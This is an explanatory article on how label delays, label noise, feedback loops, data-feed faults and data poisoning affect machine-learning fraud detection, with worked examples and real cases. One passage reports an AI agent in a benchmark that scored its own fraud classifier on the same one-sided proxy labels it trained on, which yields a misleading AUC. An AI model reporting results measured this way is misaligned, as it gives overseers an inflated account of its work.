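# Data quality and data poisoning in machine-learning fraud detection

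## How a fraud-detection model is built from data

Fraud detection means picking out the few dishonest cases among many payments, insurance claims or account applications. Banks, card companies and insurers now use machine learning for much of the first sorting. A program fits a statistical model to past cases that people have marked as fraudulent or legitimate, and the model then scores each new case by how likely it is to be fraud. Payment firms in the European Economic Area (EEA) reported €4.2 billion of fraudulent payments for 2024, 17% more than for 2023, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which the European Banking Authority (EBA) prepared with the European Central Bank.

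The mark on a past case is its *fraud label*. The model learns about fraud only from these labels and the data stored with them, so a bank that wants to catch more fraud can look for better data or a better algorithm. Which will help more depends on where the data come from and what happens to them before they reach the model.

### One transfer, from payment to retraining

Suppose that at 23:40 on a Tuesday someone logs in as a customer of an Italian bank and sends €2,400 to an account abroad. The bank receives very little information about the transfer. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), which uses real transfers from a large banking group, lists the main fields: the amount, the customer's identifier, the date and time, the internet address of the connection, the country and network it comes from, an identifier for the online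 session, and the beneficiary's account number (the IBAN) with its country code. These fields don't establish whether the customer or a thief made the transfer. According to *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, a chapter of the Université Libre de Bruxelles's online textbook, the Fraud Detection Handbook (2022), it is close to impossible to tell fraudulent from genuine payments using raw fields alone.

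Fraud usually breaks with the customer's habits, so the bank's software looks up the account's history and computes *aggregated features* from it. Suppose the customer made 11 transfers in the preceding 30 days, worth €1,980 in all, and none went to this beneficiary. The new transfer of €2,400 raises the 30-day total to €4,380 and is €2,220 above the customer's average of €180. A yes-or-no feature for "new beneficiary" changes to yes. One of the feature sets that Carminati and colleagues used contains 26 aggregated features, many of them computed over windows of an hour, a day and 30 days, and only one raw field, the amount. With that set, the model doesn't receive the account number, only information about how that account relates to the customer's past.

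The model turns these numbers into a score, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank compares the score with thresholds it chose. The bank allows the transfer if the score is low and blocks it if the score is very high. For scores in between, the bank can raise an alert so that a person checks the case.

Real systems use simpler controls alongside the model. In the card system described in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, the terminal first checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and fixed rules deny some payments outright, for example an internet payment through an unsecured website. Only after these checks does the system use aggregated features, which feed both the trained model and a set of hand-written scoring rules. One such rule might give a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on a different continent. Speed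 is one reason for this order. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit for a check during the payment at about 100 milliseconds, which usually leaves time only for simple rules and for models that use raw fields. A fuller check, with features from the card's history, follows once the payment has gone through, to block the card before the next fraud.

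Investigators then work through the alerts. They call the customer, ask whether the payment was genuine and record the answer, which becomes the label. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook, they can check only a few alerts per day and may ignore further alerts when too many prove false. Since they also look at other recent payments on a suspect card, one alert can yield several labels. Customers supply more labels by reporting frauds that the system missed, sometimes weeks afterwards. A payment that leads to no alert and no complaint stays recorded as legitimate, even if it was fraudulent.

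Finally, the €2,400 transfer, with its features and label, becomes one row in the table the bank uses to train its next model. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues treat this periodic *retraining* on new transactions as the expected behaviour of current systems. A correct label will make the next model slightly better at judging late transfers to new beneficiaries, but if a thief sent the money and nobody noticed, the model will rate such transfers as slightly safer than they are.

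### Recall, precision and the problem of rare events

Three ratios describe how well a model does at a given threshold. *Recall* is the share of all frauds that the model flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged payments that are frauds. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate payments that the model flags. Precision and the false positive rate measure false alarms against different totals, so a model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

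Accuracy, the share of all payments that the model classifies correctly, is nearly useless for judging a fraud-detection model. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* gives an example with ten payments, two of them fraudulent. When the threshold is so high that the model flags nothing, it misses both frauds but is still 80% accurate. At a threshold of 0.3, it catches both frauds but also flags two legitimate payments, so its accuracy is again 80%.

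If a model with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 2,000 are frauds, it flags 1,600 of the frauds. It also flags 1% of the 998,000 legitimate payments, producing 9,980 false alarms. Investigators receive 11,580 alerts, and 13.8% of them are frauds. The model's accuracy is just under 99%, lower than the 99.8% of a model that never flags anything.

The cause is the base rate, the share of frauds among all payments. If π stands for that share, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, then

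precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is also tiny. π is usually smaller than in this example. In the EBA figures for 2022 to 2024, fraud made up 0.014% to 0.016% of card payments by number and 0.002% to 0.003% of credit transfers. With the same recall and false positive rate, those shares give much lower precision.

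| Share of frauds | Frauds per million payments | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (the example above) | 2,000 | 1,600 | 9,980 | 13.8% |
| 0.015% (EEA card payments) | 150 | 120 | about 10,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.003% (EEA credit transfers, upper figure) | 30 | 24 | about 10,000 | 0.24% |

For half of the alerts on credit transfers to be real frauds at the same recall, the model could raise only one false alarm per roughly 42,000 legitimate transfers. These fraud shares count only the fraud that payment firms reported, so the true shares may be somewhat higher, but they would have to be orders of magnitude higher for false alarms to stop being a problem.

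In practice, a bank raises the threshold until its staff can handle the alerts, which sacrifices some recall. The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. The Fraud Detection Handbook favours precision when payments are blocked automatically, since every false alarm stops an honest customer, and recall when people review the alerts, up to the number they can check. Missing a fraud usually costs more than checking a good payment, but there is no agreed way to price either, partly because wrongly blocking a card costs much more than a phone call.

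To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers often plot precision against recall at every possible threshold and report the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect. Nguyen and colleagues used this measure on 30 million card transactions from a large payment company, of which 0.0263% were fraudulent. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, scored 0.163 with raw fields alone. Adding 13 aggregated features, such as the sum spent in the same country over the past 24 hours, raised the score to 0.219. This gain of about a third came from data the company already held and the same type of model, but both scores are still far from perfect, even with a professional system's data.

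### Boosted trees and concept drift

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-boosted decision trees as still a common production choice for fraud detection. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the beneficiary is new and, if so, whether the amount is more than €1,000 above the customer's average. Each path through the questions ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, fits each to the remaining errors of the earlier trees, and adds their outputs to get the score.

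Tree-based models suit payment data. A payment record mixes amounts in euros, counts and yes-or-no flags, and a tree can split each column at whatever value is useful without first putting them on a common scale. Trees also handle combinations easily, which helps because a new beneficiary matters far more when the amount is unusual. Once trained, a set of trees produces a result quickly. Zeng and colleagues add that neural networks designed for tables do not consistently beat tree-based methods, but they base both statements on earlier literature and did not survey which models banks use. However, in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a neural network that processes a card's payments in sequence outperformed a random forest. They did not test boosted trees.

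Whatever the algorithm, a model fitted once gets worse with time. Customers spend differently on weekdays, at weekends and on holiday, and their habits shift over the years. Fraudsters drop methods that have stopped working and try others. This change is called *concept drift*. For example, a bank might have fitted its model when most thieves made one large transfer, but thieves now make many small ones. The old records are still correct, but they describe a kind of fraud that has become rare. Retraining is the usual remedy, but it works only as fast as new labels arrive.

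The same loop applies beyond bank transfers. For card payments, the merchant and terminal take the place of the beneficiary's account. In insurance, the claim form supplies the raw fields, the claimant's earlier claims supply the aggregated features, and a claims handler does the investigator's work. Account opening is harder because a new applicant has no history with the bank, so the model must rely on what the applicant states and on what outside sources, such as credit bureaus, hold about that person. This matters for security because a fraudster can influence the fields of a transaction and anything self-reported but, as Zeng and colleagues point out, cannot freely alter credit-bureau records, internal risk scores or an account's history.

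### Where the data can fail

Bad data can enter this loop at three places, one of which is the label. If the bank marks the thief's €2,400 transfer as legitimate, the model learns from a false example, and the harm lasts as long as that row stays in the training data.

Faults can also enter through the input at the time of decision. Even a sound model can give a bad score if a field arrives empty, late or false. Aggregated features can spread such faults. If the bank's system stores one earlier transfer twice, the duplicate distorts the customer's totals, counts and averages, and the 30-day figures stay wrong until the duplicate is more than 30 days old.

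The third place is the test data, the labelled records that the bank holds back to measure recall and precision. Faults there don't change the model, but they mislead the people who decide whether to trust it. This could easily happen with data like that of Carminati and colleagues. Their main datasets held only legitimate transfers, so they added synthetic frauds, based on scenarios worked out with experts, until these made up about 1% of the records. That is a reasonable way to get frauds to train on, but 1% is several hundred times the share of fraud among European credit transfers. On data with that mix, the model from the worked example would show a precision of 45%.

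Faults can also be accidental or deliberate, and deliberate ones differ in whether the attacker acts before or after the model is trained. An accidental error is unplanned, such as a server clock that records the 23:40 transfer as 11:40. Evasion means shaping a case so that a trained model misjudges it. For example, a thief who has studied the customer's history might split the €2,400 into transfers of the usual size. Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the resulting model makes the errors the attacker wants.

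When a fraud-detection model is retrained on its own traffic, a fraudulent transfer that evades it can also poison the training data. The transfer enters that data as legitimate and can shift the next model in the fraudster's favour. Paladini and colleagues built their attack on this process, but how far it threatens a real bank is in dispute. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) thought it extremely hard for fraudsters, even many working in parallel, to inject enough transactions to shift a model trained on a production system's enormous volume. They added that fraudsters might get round this because retraining can give the most recent records disproportionate influence.

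## Fraud labels that arrive late, never or wrong

For most rows in a fraud table, "legitimate" means only that nobody has reported a problem so far. How often that label is wrong depends on where the bank gets its labels. They come from its investigators, customers who report a loss, card disputes and, for money laundering, the reports the bank files with the authorities.

### What each source of labels misses

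Investigators' verdicts can improve fraud models. In *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024), adding human annotations to the training data of several models raised their AUC (how reliably a model ranks frauds above honest cases) by 7.24% on average and their recall by 6.81% on the first of two datasets. Spreading each verdict to related transactions added roughly another 2% to both.

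But investigators mostly see what the current model flags, and the phone calls they rely on work best when the thief acted without the customer. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the fraudster persuades the customer to send the money. A customer who is asked whether they made the transfer will truthfully say yes, and the alert may be recorded as a false alarm. UK banks confirmed 248,070 APP cases in 2025, compared with 3.81 million cases of unauthorised fraud, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by the banking trade body UK Finance, as cited by the compliance firm Neopay (2026). The APP figure excludes scams that were mistaken for genuine payments.

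Firms that screen new accounts have a related gap. Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, writes from the fraud-prevention team of Amazon's cloud business. Fraudsters there try out combinations of details until one gets past the model, and they abandon the accounts that they used for practice. Such an account looks wrong but never does anything that would justify closing it, so it stays in the data as legitimate. (Some fraudsters may leave such accounts behind on purpose, which belongs to data poisoning.)

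Customers can recognise a payment they never made, but they have to notice it and tell someone. In *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), the UK's Office for National Statistics estimated 4.5 million incidents of fraud from its survey for the year to June 2026. Over the same year, Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 reports directly. The gap between the counts overstates how much fraud banks don't know about, because the counts cover different populations and a victim who doesn't contact Report Fraud may still call the bank.

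Refunds give a better idea of how many frauds come to light. ONS estimated that about 3 million frauds involved a loss in the year to March 2025. Victims got all their money back in 85% of those involving bank and credit accounts, 48% of those in retail and 40% of the rest. Whoever paid a refund must have known about the fraud, so most bank and credit account frauds with a loss do come to light. A large share of the other frauds may go unreported, but the figures don't separate victims who didn't report from those whose claims failed. Victims mentioned shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13% of all incidents, which may explain why some didn't report.

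Refunds may also affect whether scam victims call their bank, since they have less to gain from doing so. Banks refund almost all unauthorised fraud, but only 61% of authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2025 (£354.3 million), according to UK Finance (2026). A report also doesn't prove that a scam took place. Reported APP scam losses include some that turn out not to be reimbursable, and the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) could not remove them from its figures. Some of those claims may not have been scams.

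A *chargeback* is a card payment reversed after the cardholder disputes it. Chargebacks are convenient fraud labels because even merchants who know nothing else about the card receive them. But they miss any fraud on statements that nobody reads, and only 72% of people in the ONS survey said they regularly check the transactions on their statements.

Chargebacks can also cause genuine purchases to be labelled as fraud. A customer might buy a pair of shoes, keep them and tell the bank that someone stole the card. The bank reverses the payment and records a card theft, so the next model is trained to treat an ordinary purchase, made from the customer's own phone and delivered to the customer's own address, as an example of theft. Other customers dispute a payment in good faith because they don't recognise the merchant's name or have forgotten that a relative used the card. Tittelfitz expects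 honest cases labelled as fraud to be much rarer than fraud labelled as honest, since customers can complain and have the record corrected. That reasoning is plausible for a blocked account but fails for a false dispute, because the customer who could correct the label profits from it.

Suspicious-activity reports, which banks file with the authorities when they suspect money laundering, are weaker evidence still. *AMLgentex* (2025), a project that supplies data for research on laundering, points out that a filed report doesn't establish that a crime took place. A conviction would, but banks rarely hear of one, and by the time they do, the launderers may have changed their methods. A model trained on filed reports therefore learns to predict what the bank's staff will report, and it will miss methods that they have long overlooked.

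### How late the labels come

*Verification latency* is the time between an event and the arrival of its label. In *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022) distinguish three kinds: null latency, where the label arrives immediately; intermediate latency, where it arrives after a finite delay; and extreme latency, where it never arrives. Fraud labels have a mixture of intermediate and extreme latency, although much machine-learning research assumes null latency.

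Nguyen and colleagues measured the delay between the first fraud on a card and the bank blocking it, using data from a real card system. Only about 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour and about 30% within a day. Most of the rest were blocked within a week to ten days. If the bank trained a model on yesterday's payments, about 70% of the newly compromised cards would therefore still be labelled legitimate. One such card can add several mislabelled payments to the training data, because more than 90% of the cards had another payment within a day of the first fraud and about 70% had three. These delays understate the problem because they exclude cards that were never blocked.

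A bank can train early, on labels that still miss many recent frauds, or wait for the labels to mature and train on fraud that is weeks old. Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, studied this choice with about 6.5 million records from one bank. For each beneficiary account that a customer added, the model estimated the chance of a fraudulent transfer to it in the next 30 days. The bank identified most of the fraudulent accounts within a few days, and after 30 days it automatically labelled every account not identified as fraudulent as genuine. September's labels were therefore complete at the end of October, and a model that waited for them could start work in early November.

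Some of the models in the study, such as an adaptive random forest, updated whenever a label arrived and could learn from a fraud within days, while the boosted trees learned only from complete months of data. The test ran from January to August 2022 and covered about 540,000 accounts a month, of which roughly one in a thousand was fraudulent. The scores are averages of the area under the precision-recall curve.

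| How the model learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest, updated as each label arrived | 0.142 |
| Boosted trees, retrained monthly on one complete month | 0.192 |
| Boosted trees, trained once on autumn 2021 and then left alone | 0.199 |
| Boosted trees, the last three monthly models combined | 0.207 |
| Boosted trees, retrained monthly on three complete months | 0.234 |

The model that was never updated beat the one retrained on a single month, on average and in four of the eight months, though it did worse in April, June and July. Amekoe and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of fraud. One month supplies only about 500 examples of fraud, so the model learned more from three older months together than from the newest one alone.

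On this bank's data, instant updating was no substitute for a few months of complete labels, but that doesn't mean waiting is harmless. The fast learner and the slow ones used different algorithms, so part of the gap may not be due to timing, and the study didn't include boosted trees trained on immature labels. On artificial data, where the researchers could set the delay, late labels slowed every model's recovery after a sudden large change and made little difference after a mild one. The harm from waiting therefore depends on how abruptly fraudsters change their methods, which the bank can't know in advance.

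Late labels also make it hard to tell when a model has gone stale. Banks can set an alarm to go off when a model's error rate climbs, but they need labels to calculate that rate. Castellani and colleagues tested such alarms on data unrelated to fraud. When labels were few and long delayed, the alarms either missed the change or went off after the model had recovered.

Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that old labels cannot support any claim about today unless the bank makes an assumption about how fast risk can change. The proof compares two unrealistic extremes, one in which every payment that the bank approved automatically today is honest and one in which every one is fraudulent. None of these payments has a label yet, so the information the bank has is identical in both cases. Any procedure that uses only this information therefore gives the same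 answer in both, and in one of them the answer is badly wrong.

The older the labels, the more the result depends on that assumption. In Deng's framework, which takes its labels from randomly chosen audits, a bank allows for a certain drift per day and multiplies it by the average age of the labels. If the bank allows for 0.01 percentage points a day but the real drift is 0.03, and the labels are 20 days old on average, the fraud rate among approved payments can exceed the promised limit by 0.4 percentage points, which is a lot when the overall fraud rate is a few hundredths of a percent.

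### What hidden frauds do to the measurements

Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 998,000 are legitimate and 2,000 are fraudulent, but its records label 600 of the frauds as legitimate. The model's actual false positive rate is 0.1%, so it raises 998 false alarms.

In the first scenario, the model flags hidden frauds as often as the others, 80% of the time. It catches 1,600 frauds in 2,598 alerts, a true precision of 61.6%. But 480 of the 1,600 carry the wrong label, so the bank counts them as false alarms and measures a precision of only 43.1%.

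Now assume that the model flags 80% of the 1,400 known frauds and none of the 600 hidden ones. The bank still measures a recall of 80%, but the model catches only 1,120 of the 2,000 frauds, a true recall of 56%. Of the 880 frauds it misses, the bank's records identify only 280.

| | True, if hidden frauds are flagged like the rest | Measured | True, if no hidden fraud is flagged | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
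| Recall | 80% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Precision | 61.6% | 43.1% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| False positive rate | 0.100% | 0.148% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Which case is closer to the truth depends on why the frauds are hidden. If their labels are late, the hidden frauds resemble the known ones, and measured precision is lower than true precision. If they belong to a type of scam that victims don't report, the model has had no correctly labelled examples to learn from, and measured recall is unreliable. A real bank will have hidden frauds of both kinds.

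A very large share of fraud labels can arrive late. The method in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) flagged 466 accounts in a one-day snapshot of a real platform, and only 81 of them were on the list of known fraudsters, a precision of 17.4%. A check of 20 of the other 385 found that the platform had since deactivated all 20, with case notes consistent with payment fraud. From this the paper estimates that the true precision is at least 87%. Twenty accounts are a small sample, and deactivation is not independent proof of fraud, but most of the apparent false alarms were evidently fraud that had not yet been labelled.

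A simulation allows label errors to be counted exactly, because its makers know who is guilty. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle company data, a delivery firm's risk software had warned 659 couriers in the first half of a year. It deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. Of the 456 it never deactivated, 254 were also thieves. Labels based on these deactivations would therefore be right for 98% of the couriers marked as thieves but wrong for 56% of those left unmarked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained a classifier on the deactivations, together with theft cases that staff had confirmed, and reached a high AUC of 0.932 on later data. It calculated that score using the same one-sided labels, so the score does not measure how well the classifier detects the thieves they miss. Astra noted that its labels were proxies, and the longer version of its instructions had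 recommended using them.

### Class-conditional noise and the corrected false positive rate

Statisticians call label noise *class-conditional* when the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class. In the worked example 30% of the frauds have the wrong label and no legitimate payment does. If η is the share of frauds that go unrecorded and p is the true probability that a payment is fraudulent, then

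probability of a recorded fraud = (1 − η)p.

*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) uses this formula and treats every case without a confirmed fraud as unverified rather than legitimate. With η at 0.3, a payment with a 50% probability of being fraudulent has only a 35% probability of being recorded as fraud. A model that fits the labels perfectly would score payments too low but still rank them correctly, because every probability shrinks by the same factor. The ranking goes wrong when η differs between payments, as it surely does if victims report stolen cards more readily than romance scams.

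Tittelfitz found his models fairly robust to label noise during training and worried more about its effect on the measured false positive rate, which firms use to set the threshold. If the measured rate is higher than the true rate, as with the 0.148% above, the firm sets the threshold higher than it needs to protect honest customers and lets more fraud through. An obvious fix is to use the model to correct the labels before measuring. The firm relabels the highest-scoring "legitimate" records as fraud until the total matches the true number of frauds, which the method assumes the firm knows.

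In the worked example, the model flagged 1,478 payments labelled legitimate, of which 480 were hidden frauds and 998 were honest. The bank knows that 600 frauds are missing, so it relabels the 600 highest scorers as fraud, all of which come from those 1,478. That leaves 878 apparent false alarms and an apparent false-alarm rate of 0.088%, below the true 0.1%. The other 120 hidden frauds scored below the threshold, so the method misses them and wrongly relabels at least 120 honest payments instead.

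In general, let e be the number of honest payments that the cleaning wrongly relabels. When the total is right, the same number of hidden frauds stay undiscovered. With N legitimate payments in all,

true rate − estimated rate = (e / N) × (a − b),

where a is the share of the wrongly relabelled payments that score above the threshold and b is the same share among the frauds left undiscovered. (The paper prints a different factor in front of the bracket, apparently through a slip in its use of conditional probability, but the sign is unaffected.) A model that cleans its own test data relabels only high scorers, so a is as large as it can be. Tittelfitz proves that, among methods which reach the right total with the same number of mistakes, this one always gives the lowest estimate of the false positive rate. The model has in effect marked its own exam.

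He uses other models to clean the labels. He splits the training data into separate slices and trains a small boosted-tree model on each. These "micro-models" vote on every test record, and he changes the labels of the records with the most fraud votes until the total is right. The micro-models also make mistakes, but their mistakes are less closely related to the tested model's scores, so a and b move closer together. He tried this on real sign-ups for cloud accounts, counting as legitimate every account the company had not marked as fraudulent by 1 January. He also tried CleanLab, an existing tool that uses the tested model's scores more cautiously.

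| True false positive rate | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate without cleaning | 2.9% | 4.5% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| CleanLab | 2.3% | 3.9% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Micro-models | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| The tested model cleans its own data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 5.9% |

The micro-models come closest in every column, but they still estimate 0.2% when the true rate is 1%. A firm that relied on that estimate would lower its threshold and stop far more honest customers than it intended. On a public set of online card payments, where Tittelfitz flipped 30% of the fraud labels himself, the micro-models estimated the 1% rate almost exactly, against 1.6% without cleaning. The method seems to handle artificial noise better than real noise. The requirement to know the total number of frauds can also be hard to meet. Experts can recheck a sample of sign-ups, but they can't find a scam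 in the payment records if the victim has never reported it.

### Blocked payments and the feedback loop

A bank will often hear about a fraud it let through, but it may never find out that a payment it blocked was honest. Labels that exist only for some cases, because earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could see, are called *selective labels*. According to figures relayed by Neopay, UK Finance counts £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud as prevented in 2025, more than the £1.28 billion that criminals stole through all kinds of payment fraud. Customers will have confirmed by phone that some of the blocked payments were fraudulent, but any other labels rest on the bank's own judgement.

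*SR-Fraud* (2026), a detection system built on a language model, infers the missing outcomes of blocked payments from similar cases. It scores payments from 1 to 5 and by default blocks those that score 4 or 5. To identify which payments scoring 4 could safely be released, it uses the known outcomes of similar payments that scored 3 and were allowed through. This assumes that payments just above the blocking threshold resemble those just below it. That is reasonable near the threshold, but the method offers little help with payments that scored 5.

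The bank still has to decide what to do with blocked cases when it retrains. If it leaves them out, the next model is trained without the frauds that the old one detected most easily. If it stores them all as frauds, the next model is trained on the old one's false alarms as if they were frauds. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, call storing them all as frauds common practice. Most of them worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, and they tested the effects of this practice over several rounds.

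The data were more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a large retail bank, made over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. The first model was trained on three months of applications. The fourth month was used to set the threshold so that the model would flag 5% of legitimate applicants, the most that banks usually tolerate, and the fifth month was used for testing. The experiment had four rounds, each starting one month later than the last. From the second round on, the applications labeled as fraud for training and for setting the threshold were the frauds that earlier models had missed and everything those models had flagged, rightly or wrongly, while the test month kept its real labels.

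A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows why this goes wrong so fast. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches half of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It also flags 4,950 honest applicants, who are then labelled as frauds. Together with the 1,000 real frauds, that makes 5,950 fraud labels, 83% of them on honest people. The next model is trained to flag applicants like them. The bank sets its threshold to flag 5% of applicants labelled legitimate, which adds about 4,700 honest people. The original 4,950 don't count towards that 5% because they are labelled as frauds. If the new model flags both groups, the real false positive rate is close to 10%, while the bank's own figures still show 5%.

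Pombal and colleagues measured the same pattern. The believed rate stayed at 5% throughout, while the real rate roughly tripled between the first round and the last, according to their text. The share of honest older applicants the model turned away rose from 8% to 30%. For younger applicants the paper gives 15% in both rounds, which contradicts the threefold rise and is probably a misprint.

The experiment is a harsh version of the loop, with no investigators who clear flagged applicants and no applicants who complain. Either would remove some of the false labels, but corrections are least likely at account opening, because a rejected applicant can go to another bank. The experiment also covers only one bank, and its "real" labels come from that bank's records, including any errors in them.

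Two common fixes did not solve the problem. The first set separate thresholds for older and younger applicants to give both groups the same false positive rate. This equalised the rates only on the contaminated labels, and the gap between the groups in the test month still tended to widen from round to round. The second fix, dropping the oldest training data, seemed to bring the believed rate closer to the real one but widened the gap between the age groups.

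## Missing, faulty or falsified data at the time of decision

A model trained on perfect labels can still misjudge a payment if the data it receives about that payment is wrong. The bank's software may corrupt the data, or a fraudster may supply false information.

### How one broken field changes a score

With correct inputs, the late-night transfer of €2,400 to a new beneficiary scored 0.87. Three everyday faults could change that.

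A software update might change the format of the amount. Italians write two thousand four hundred as "2.400", which a program that expects English notation reads as 2.4. If the lookup of past beneficiaries times out, the software might record "no", the usual answer, for whether the beneficiary is new. If the customer's whole history fails to load, the software might replace it with zeros.

| Input to the model | Correct | Misread amount | Failed beneficiary lookup | Zeros in place of history |
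|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €2,400 | €2.40 | €2,400 | €2,400 |
| 30-day total | €4,380 | €1,982.40 | €4,380 | €2,400 |
| Difference from the customer's average | +€2,220 | −€177.60 | +€2,220 | +€2,400 |
| New beneficiary | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In a tree that checks whether the beneficiary is new and then whether the amount is unusually high, the failed lookup changes the first answer to no, and the misread amount changes the second to no. Either error sends the transfer down the path for ordinary payments. If most of the other trees rely on the same inputs, the score could drop below the alert threshold. The zeros leave this transfer looking suspicious, but they also make legitimate payments look suspicious, such as the customer's gas bill, which now appears to go to a new beneficiary.

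Many boosted-tree programs accept an empty field and send the record down whichever branch gave better results in training. This works as long as fields go missing for the same reasons as they did in the training data. Suppose the device field was empty in that data mainly for payments made at bank counters, where fraud was rare. The model then associates an empty device field with a lower risk of fraud. If the bank's device service crashes, the empty field makes every online payment look less risky, including fraudulent ones.

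Histories can also be out of date. A bank that recomputes its 30-day totals overnight will score a customer's second transfer of the day using totals that omit the first. An analyst who builds the training table months later can compute totals that are current at the moment of each transfer, so the model learns to rely on fresh totals that the live system can't provide. Tests on held-back rows of the same table won't reveal this mismatch, because those rows have the fresh totals too. The bank can remove the mismatch by storing the values its live system computed and training on those.

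### Two faults in live systems

Equifax, one of the large US credit bureaus, sells lenders reports and scores based on people's borrowing records. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on a scoring server. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), issued by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the server then calculated some date-based inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one. (Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.)

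Measuring from a fixed date can lower a person's score. For example, if the fixed date was a year old and a scoring formula counts late payments over the previous two years, a payment missed 30 months ago should no longer count, but it is treated as 18 months old and the person loses points for it. The formulas, which included the widely used FICO scores, had not changed, but their inputs were computed differently from the ones they were built for.

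Equifax's date error lasted three weeks. The company concluded that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Thousands may have got worse credit terms. Equifax also sold some of the miscalculated inputs directly, so scores that other companies built from them may have been wrong. The CFPB described the cause as "test code" in a live system and imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covers Equifax's poor handling of consumers' disputes. The case concerned credit scoring, but fraud models for new accounts also use bureau data, and a date error would distort them in the same way.

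A fault can also stop data from reaching the monitoring system at all. In June 2016 the UK's Metro Bank switched on an automated system to look for signs of money laundering. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks' conduct, doesn't describe it as machine learning, but the fault lay in the data feed and would have affected any model that relied on it. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the system accepted a transaction only if it already held a record of the account, and an account only if it held a record of the customer.

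When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the feed skipped the account record. The feed only picked up records time-stamped the day before processing, and these carried a time stamp from the day after. The monitoring system then rejected the customer's transactions until the account record was updated. Nobody could load them later, because the system refused transactions with past dates. Over three years, 46.5 million transactions worth £31.5 billion went unmonitored on about 166,000 accounts, although new accounts that move money on their first day are arguably among those a bank most needs to watch.

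Metro found the fault by chance in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to its main banking software. Because of this and other faults, it failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions, about 6% of the total. The FCA fined it £16.7 million, after a 30% discount for settling.

Metro later ran the missed accounts, and the same customers' other accounts, through the monitoring rules. The review covered 112.7 million transactions and produced 15,108 alerts, which led to 153 further suspicious-activity reports and 43 notices to close accounts. Metro had already filed 1,403 reports on customers in this group, so it had not missed them entirely, but the further reports came years too late to stop the transfers. The review also had a coding error that at first left out more than 1,400 customers.

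The law firm Hickman & Rose points out in *Metro Bank* that the FCA had also criticised the automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC and Santander within the previous three years, and that faulty data feeds seem to be a recurring problem.

### Devices and locations

Fraudsters can cause similar errors on purpose by supplying the values a genuine customer would produce. When someone logs in to a bank's website, the bank can compare details of the browser and device, together known as a *device fingerprint*, with those from earlier sessions. A match suggests that the real customer is logging in.

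Genesis Market, an online shop for criminals, sold copies of these details, which malware had collected from victims' computers. Its fingerprints combined a victim's device identifiers with their browser cookies, and buyers used them to get round anti-fraud software, according to Axios's *DOJ seizes stolen passwords marketplace Genesis Market* (2023). The US Department of Justice said the market had offered data from more than 1.5 million computers since March 2018, including over 80 million sets of login details, some of them for financial accounts. Britain's National Crime Agency put the number of victims at over two million, according to DW's *International sting brings down major dark web marketplace*.

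Police shut the market down in April 2023, arresting more than 100 suspects and searching 200 properties in 13 countries. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, says the FBI had worked to identify buyers who used the stolen details to commit fraud. This is good evidence that the trade was large and led to fraud, but not of how often a copied fingerprint changed a bank's decision, since some buyers may have needed only the passwords.

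A copied device fingerprint corrupts the device fields and any feature computed from them, such as whether the customer has used this device before or how many payments have come from it. A thief can also falsify the location by routing the connection through a computer in the victim's town, which changes the IP address and the apparent country and network. The payment then doesn't trigger rules that flag impossibly fast travel between payments.

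Even if a fraudster has copied the customer's device, the bank can still see from its own payment records that the beneficiary is unfamiliar and that €2,400 is far from the customer's average. The bank can also ask the customer to confirm this specific payment on a separate device. The confirmation has to be for this payment because a stolen cookie may belong to a session in which the customer had already passed the second security check. This is one way that products like those on Genesis can defeat multi-factor authentication.

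### Identities, documents and voices

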